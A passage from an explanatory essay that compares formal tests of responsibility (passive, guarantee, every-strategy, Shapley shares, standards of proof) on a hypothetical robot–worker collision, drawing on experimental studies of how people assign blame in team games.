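| Guarantee test | not responsible | responsible |
| Contributed and could have prevented it | not responsible | responsible |
| Degree of blame before the encounter | 0.30 | none given |
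| Blameworthiness, ignoring cost | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Shapley share of the risk | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Cautious Shapley share (risk after a horn 0.10 to 0.30) | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| Probability, after the collision, that the agent could have prevented it | 2/3 | 1 |
| English civil claim by the worker | owner pays in full | none given |

The positions disagree about the robot's responsibility. The worker is responsible on every yes-or-no test, because he could have waited and the robot had already made its only move.

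Some of the robot's results differ only because they answer different questions. An agent can be responsible in one sense and not in another without contradiction, as with the waiter and the guard in Karimian and colleagues' poisoning case. Two positions conflict if they answer the same question differently, or if someone has to choose between them to make a single decision, such as whether to impose a penalty.

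### Foresight and hindsight

After a five-hour siege in London, three police marksmen shot dead a barrister who had aimed a gun at the police. During the siege, the police had decided not to let his wife speak to him, because they feared he might harm her, take her hostage or kill himself sooner. An inquest jury criticised them for not considering a conversation with her or a close friend, but found that this failing had not contributed to his death. His family and friends disagreed. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) use the case in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* to show how judgements of responsibility depend on what people think would have happened.

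The jury's criticism of how the police made their decision, given what they knew, is compatible with its finding on whether the alternative would have saved the man. The police's fears are like the robot's excuse about a startled worker. They help justify the decision, but they don't show how the man would have responded to his wife.

Baier and colleagues separate strategic from causal responsibility in a similar way. Likewise, the robot's choice can have a blameworthiness of 0.25 even if the probability that the horn would have worked is two thirds.

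The definition and the theorem in *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* conflict over whether the robot can cite the startled worker as an excuse. The definition allows this and the theorem does not, but only the definition bases responsibility on what the robot could have known.

It is harder to say whether a single judgement of responsibility should combine foresight with hindsight. Lagnado and colleagues studied how ordinary people do this by asking 40 online participants to judge contestants in a game show. Each player had to click a moving dot a certain number of times before time ran out. Teams varied in size and in whether they needed every player to succeed. Participants first rated how critical one player, A, was to the team's outcome. They then saw the results of several challenges and rated A's responsibility for each result, on a scale that appears to run from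 0 to 100.

The researchers measured the difference A had made with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which depends on how many other players' results would have to change before A's mattered. Some of the average ratings were:

| Comparison | Other results that would have to change | A's importance beforehand | Responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same importance, different closeness to mattering | 2 | same | 48 |
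| | 1 | same | 58 |
| | 0 | same | 82 |
| | 0 | same | 90 |
| Same closeness to mattering, different importance | 2 | lower | 31 |
| | 2 | higher | 54 |
| | 1 | lower | 25 |
| | 1 | higher | 66 |

Both considerations affected the ratings. Importance alone correlated with them at 0.67, closeness to mattering at 0.77, and a weighted combination of the two at 0.90.

A player's importance could even outweigh the difference the player made. When all four members of a team failed, participants held A more responsible if the team had needed four successes to win than if it had needed one. Under the passive test, A would be more responsible in the team that needed one, because A's success would have won the game only in that team.

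Lagnado and colleagues also suggest measuring importance by how much a player's failure lowers the team's chance of winning, as a proportion of that chance. If a safe crossing counts as winning, the robot's silence lowered the chance from 0.80 to 0.55, or by about 31%, while the worker's step lowered it from 1 to 0. If people judge collisions as they judge these games, they should hold the worker more responsible than the robot, even if they know the horn would have stopped him.

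However, the experiment did not include a case like the crossing. Players did their tasks independently and participants saw every result, so nobody had to infer what an unseen person would have chosen. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan later found, in *Making a positive difference* (2023), that judgements of importance are closely linked to thinking about responsibility. The two ingredients may therefore be less separate than the weighted model suggests.

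A better experiment for this purpose would show participants the silent robot and the collision, then tell some of them that most workers stop for a horn and others that most do not. Researchers could then tell half of each group what this worker would have done. If the information about most workers still affected that half's ratings, those participants would be judging the robot partly by what it could have foreseen. The result would show how people use the word "responsible", but an investigator would still have to decide which question to answer.

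### Which mistake is worse

An investigator who does not know the worker's strategy can make two mistakes. She can blame a robot that could not have prevented the collision, or clear one that could have. Let $p$ be the probability that the horn would have worked, $b$ the cost of wrongly blaming the robot and $c$ the cost of wrongly clearing it. Blaming the robot has an expected cost of $(1-p)b$ and clearing it has an expected cost of $pc$, so she should blame it if

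$$p>\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

The at-least-one and every-strategy tests lie at opposite ends of this scale, provided that every fitting strategy has a positive probability:

| Standard | Implied costs | Required probability | Robot, if $p=2/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fitting strategy | wrongful blame costs nothing | above 0 | responsible |
| Balance of probability | both mistakes cost the same | above 1/2 | responsible |
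| Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio | wrongful blame costs ten times as much | above 10/11 | not responsible |
| Every fitting strategy | wrongful clearing costs nothing | 1 | not responsible |

If the investigator knows only that the collision counts give a range of 0.56 to 1, the robot is responsible under the civil standard, but the question remains undecided under the ten-to-one standard.

At the original crossing, clearing the robot still leaves the worker responsible. The choice matters more in the version where the worker moves first, steps in front of the robot and is hit when it drives on. That record fits all four of these cases:

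| If the robot had braked, the worker would have | If the worker had stayed back, the robot would have | Who could have prevented the collision? |
|---|---|---|
| kept walking | passed safely | both |
| kept walking | clipped him | robot only |
| frozen | passed safely | worker only |
| frozen | clipped him | neither |

Both agents are responsible under the at-least-one test, and neither is under the every-strategy test. Each test's verdicts are right for both agents in only one row. In the last row, each agent's strategy forced a collision whatever the other did, so both are actively responsible even though neither is passively responsible.

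Triantafyllou and colleagues would rather leave some blame unassigned than blame an agent too much. The judges in *Summers v. Tice* made both careless hunters pay, although only one had hit the victim. Jiang and Naumov treat responsibility gaps as faults that designers should try to remove. De Giacomo and colleagues start from the at-least-one test but relax it by allowing excuses.

The guarantee test protects agents from wrongful blame, but its results can depend on the order of events. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2024) gives an example like the clemency rule, under which a board and a governor must both agree to free a prisoner. Under the guarantee test, the governor is responsible for keeping the man in prison if he refuses after the board has agreed, but not if he refuses first. Under the at-least-one test, he is responsible in both cases.

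People's judgements seem to fall between the extremes. In some of the lost games that Lagnado and colleagues studied, A was equally important and could have won the game by succeeding. Participants rated A's responsibility at 84 when changing one other result would have made A's irrelevant, and at 95 when it would have taken three changes. The corresponding ratings for credit after a win were 72 and 84. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld and colleagues, 2020) examines the related idea of *counterfactual robustness*, or whether a causal link would survive changes in the surrounding circumstances. The every-strategy test makes a similar idea all-or-nothing by requiring that the agent could have prevented the outcome against every fitting strategy.

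The right values of $b$ and $c$ depend on how the verdict will be used, so no experiment can establish them. A safety engineer who wrongly suspects that a horn would have helped may waste an afternoon testing one, while a prosecutor who makes the same mistake may send an innocent person to prison. They can reasonably use different standards for the same collision, and the standards conflict only if one finding has to serve both purposes.

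### Who decides which strategies count

De Giacomo and colleagues count every strategy that satisfies the specification, even those that look irrational, because the environment in their model need not be rational and the agent knows this. In their 2024 paper, Parker and colleagues also count every strategy, because their agents know nothing about one another. These assumptions are sensible for a robot facing the weather or a complete stranger. But on a site where nobody has ever been startled by a horn, they excuse the robot on the grounds that a worker might be startled, even if no such worker exists.

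The next table shows how the robot's position changes when the investigator excludes certain workers:

| Excluded strategies | At least one fitting strategy | Every fitting strategy | Does the robot have an excuse? | Guarantee test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | responsible | not responsible | yes | not responsible |
| step/wait | responsible | not responsible | no | not responsible |
| step/step | responsible | responsible | yes | not responsible |
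| step/wait and step/step | responsible | responsible | no | responsible |
| wait/step | not responsible | not responsible | not needed | not responsible |

The second row excludes only the startled worker. The robot's excuse depended on him, so it no longer holds. But he was already inconsistent with the record, so excluding him makes it no clearer whether the robot could have prevented this collision.

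In the third row, the robot could have prevented the collision against every strategy that fits the record. It could not have guaranteed safety, because before the encounter it had to allow for a startled worker. The every-strategy and guarantee tests therefore agree when every strategy is admissible but can disagree when the investigator rules some out.

The choice has a smaller effect when the investigator uses probabilities. If she treats the 5% of workers who were startled as wait/wait workers instead, the robot's blameworthiness rises from 0.25 to 0.30. But whether the robot has an excuse depends entirely on whether she considers such a worker possible.

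Each side will want a different list, because the manufacturer benefits from keeping the startled worker on it and the injured worker benefits from excluding him. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people are good at building causal models that favour their own side of an argument. They also stress that choosing a model is part of any dispute about responsibility, although once the variables are chosen, the world determines how they affect one another.

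Collision counts can sometimes show whether startled workers exist. The counts from the original crossing do not settle the question, but the contractors in the earlier example stepped out in 5% of encounters with silence and 30% with a horn. If the two sets of encounters are comparable, the horn must have startled contractors into stepping out in at least 25% of encounters. If the robot could not tell contractors from regular workers, an investigator should let it cite a startled worker as an excuse.

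Such evidence can show that a strategy should be on the list, but it will rarely show that nobody could have followed a given strategy, so someone still has to decide when one is too unlikely to count. The arrangement least open to suspicion is for a person with no stake in the result to write the specification before any accident, using records from the site, and to state how rare a response must be before a robot may ignore it.

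### Verdicts and shares

Some methods give a separate verdict on each agent, some give each agent a degree of responsibility, and others divide a fixed total among the agents. An example from the 2023 paper by Parker and colleagues illustrates the difference: three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. The Shapley calculation for this example treats the loss of the car as 1.

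| Method | Each man | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Passive or active test | not responsible | none |
| Contributive test | responsible | none |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |

Degrees of responsibility can correctly add up to 3/2 because they are not shares of a single whole. As Lagnado and colleagues explain, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that several people can each be fully responsible for what they do together. Courts do not normally shorten a murderer's sentence merely because he had accomplices.

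Experiments also suggest that people do not simply divide a fixed amount of blame equally. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) studied teams of four. In one challenge, players C and D both had to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. The study compared teams in which only B succeeded with teams in which only C succeeded. Three players failed in each case, so equal division would give A the same blame in both.

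Participants blamed A more when C had succeeded than when B had. B's success made A's unnecessary, while C's success brought the team closer to needing A. In a second challenge, the team needed D to succeed, along with either C or both A and B. Participants then blamed A more when B had succeeded, because B's success could help only if A succeeded too.

These results count against equal division but not against the Shapley value, which predicts both differences correctly when applied to the players who failed. A's share in the first challenge is then 0 when B succeeded and 1/6 when C succeeded. In the second challenge, it is 1/6 when B succeeded and 0 when C succeeded.

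Other results are harder to reconcile with any method based only on the outcome. Lagnado and colleagues describe a game in which four players estimated the number of triangles in a figure. Players with less accurate estimates received more blame for a loss, even when the extra error did not affect the team's result. Participants apparently judged both how well each person had played and what difference that person's play had made.

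Verdicts and shares are often answers to different questions. The passive test identifies who could have prevented the harm, and Mu and Najib's formula divides responsibility for it. If the worker at the crossing followed wait/step, he and the robot are both passively responsible, and the formula gives each of them half. Baier and colleagues define both kinds of responsibility in one framework and use cooperative game theory to calculate the quantities.

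The positions conflict over whether someone can be partly responsible when they could not have changed the outcome alone. Under the passive test, each man pushing the car bears no responsibility, but under the Shapley value he bears a third. The game-show experiment supports assigning some responsibility in such cases, because participants gave A an average rating of 48 even when two other results would have had to change for A's to matter. However, this is evidence about how people judge team games, and it would not oblige a court to punish anyone.

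If several people have to pay for a £90,000 loss, their shares must add up to £90,000. Triantafyllou and colleagues' impossibility result means that no rule for dividing the loss can have every property they wanted. The people choosing the rule have to decide which property to give up, for example by accepting that an agent who improves its policy may sometimes owe more. An accident report that only lists who could have prevented a collision does not need to divide anything.
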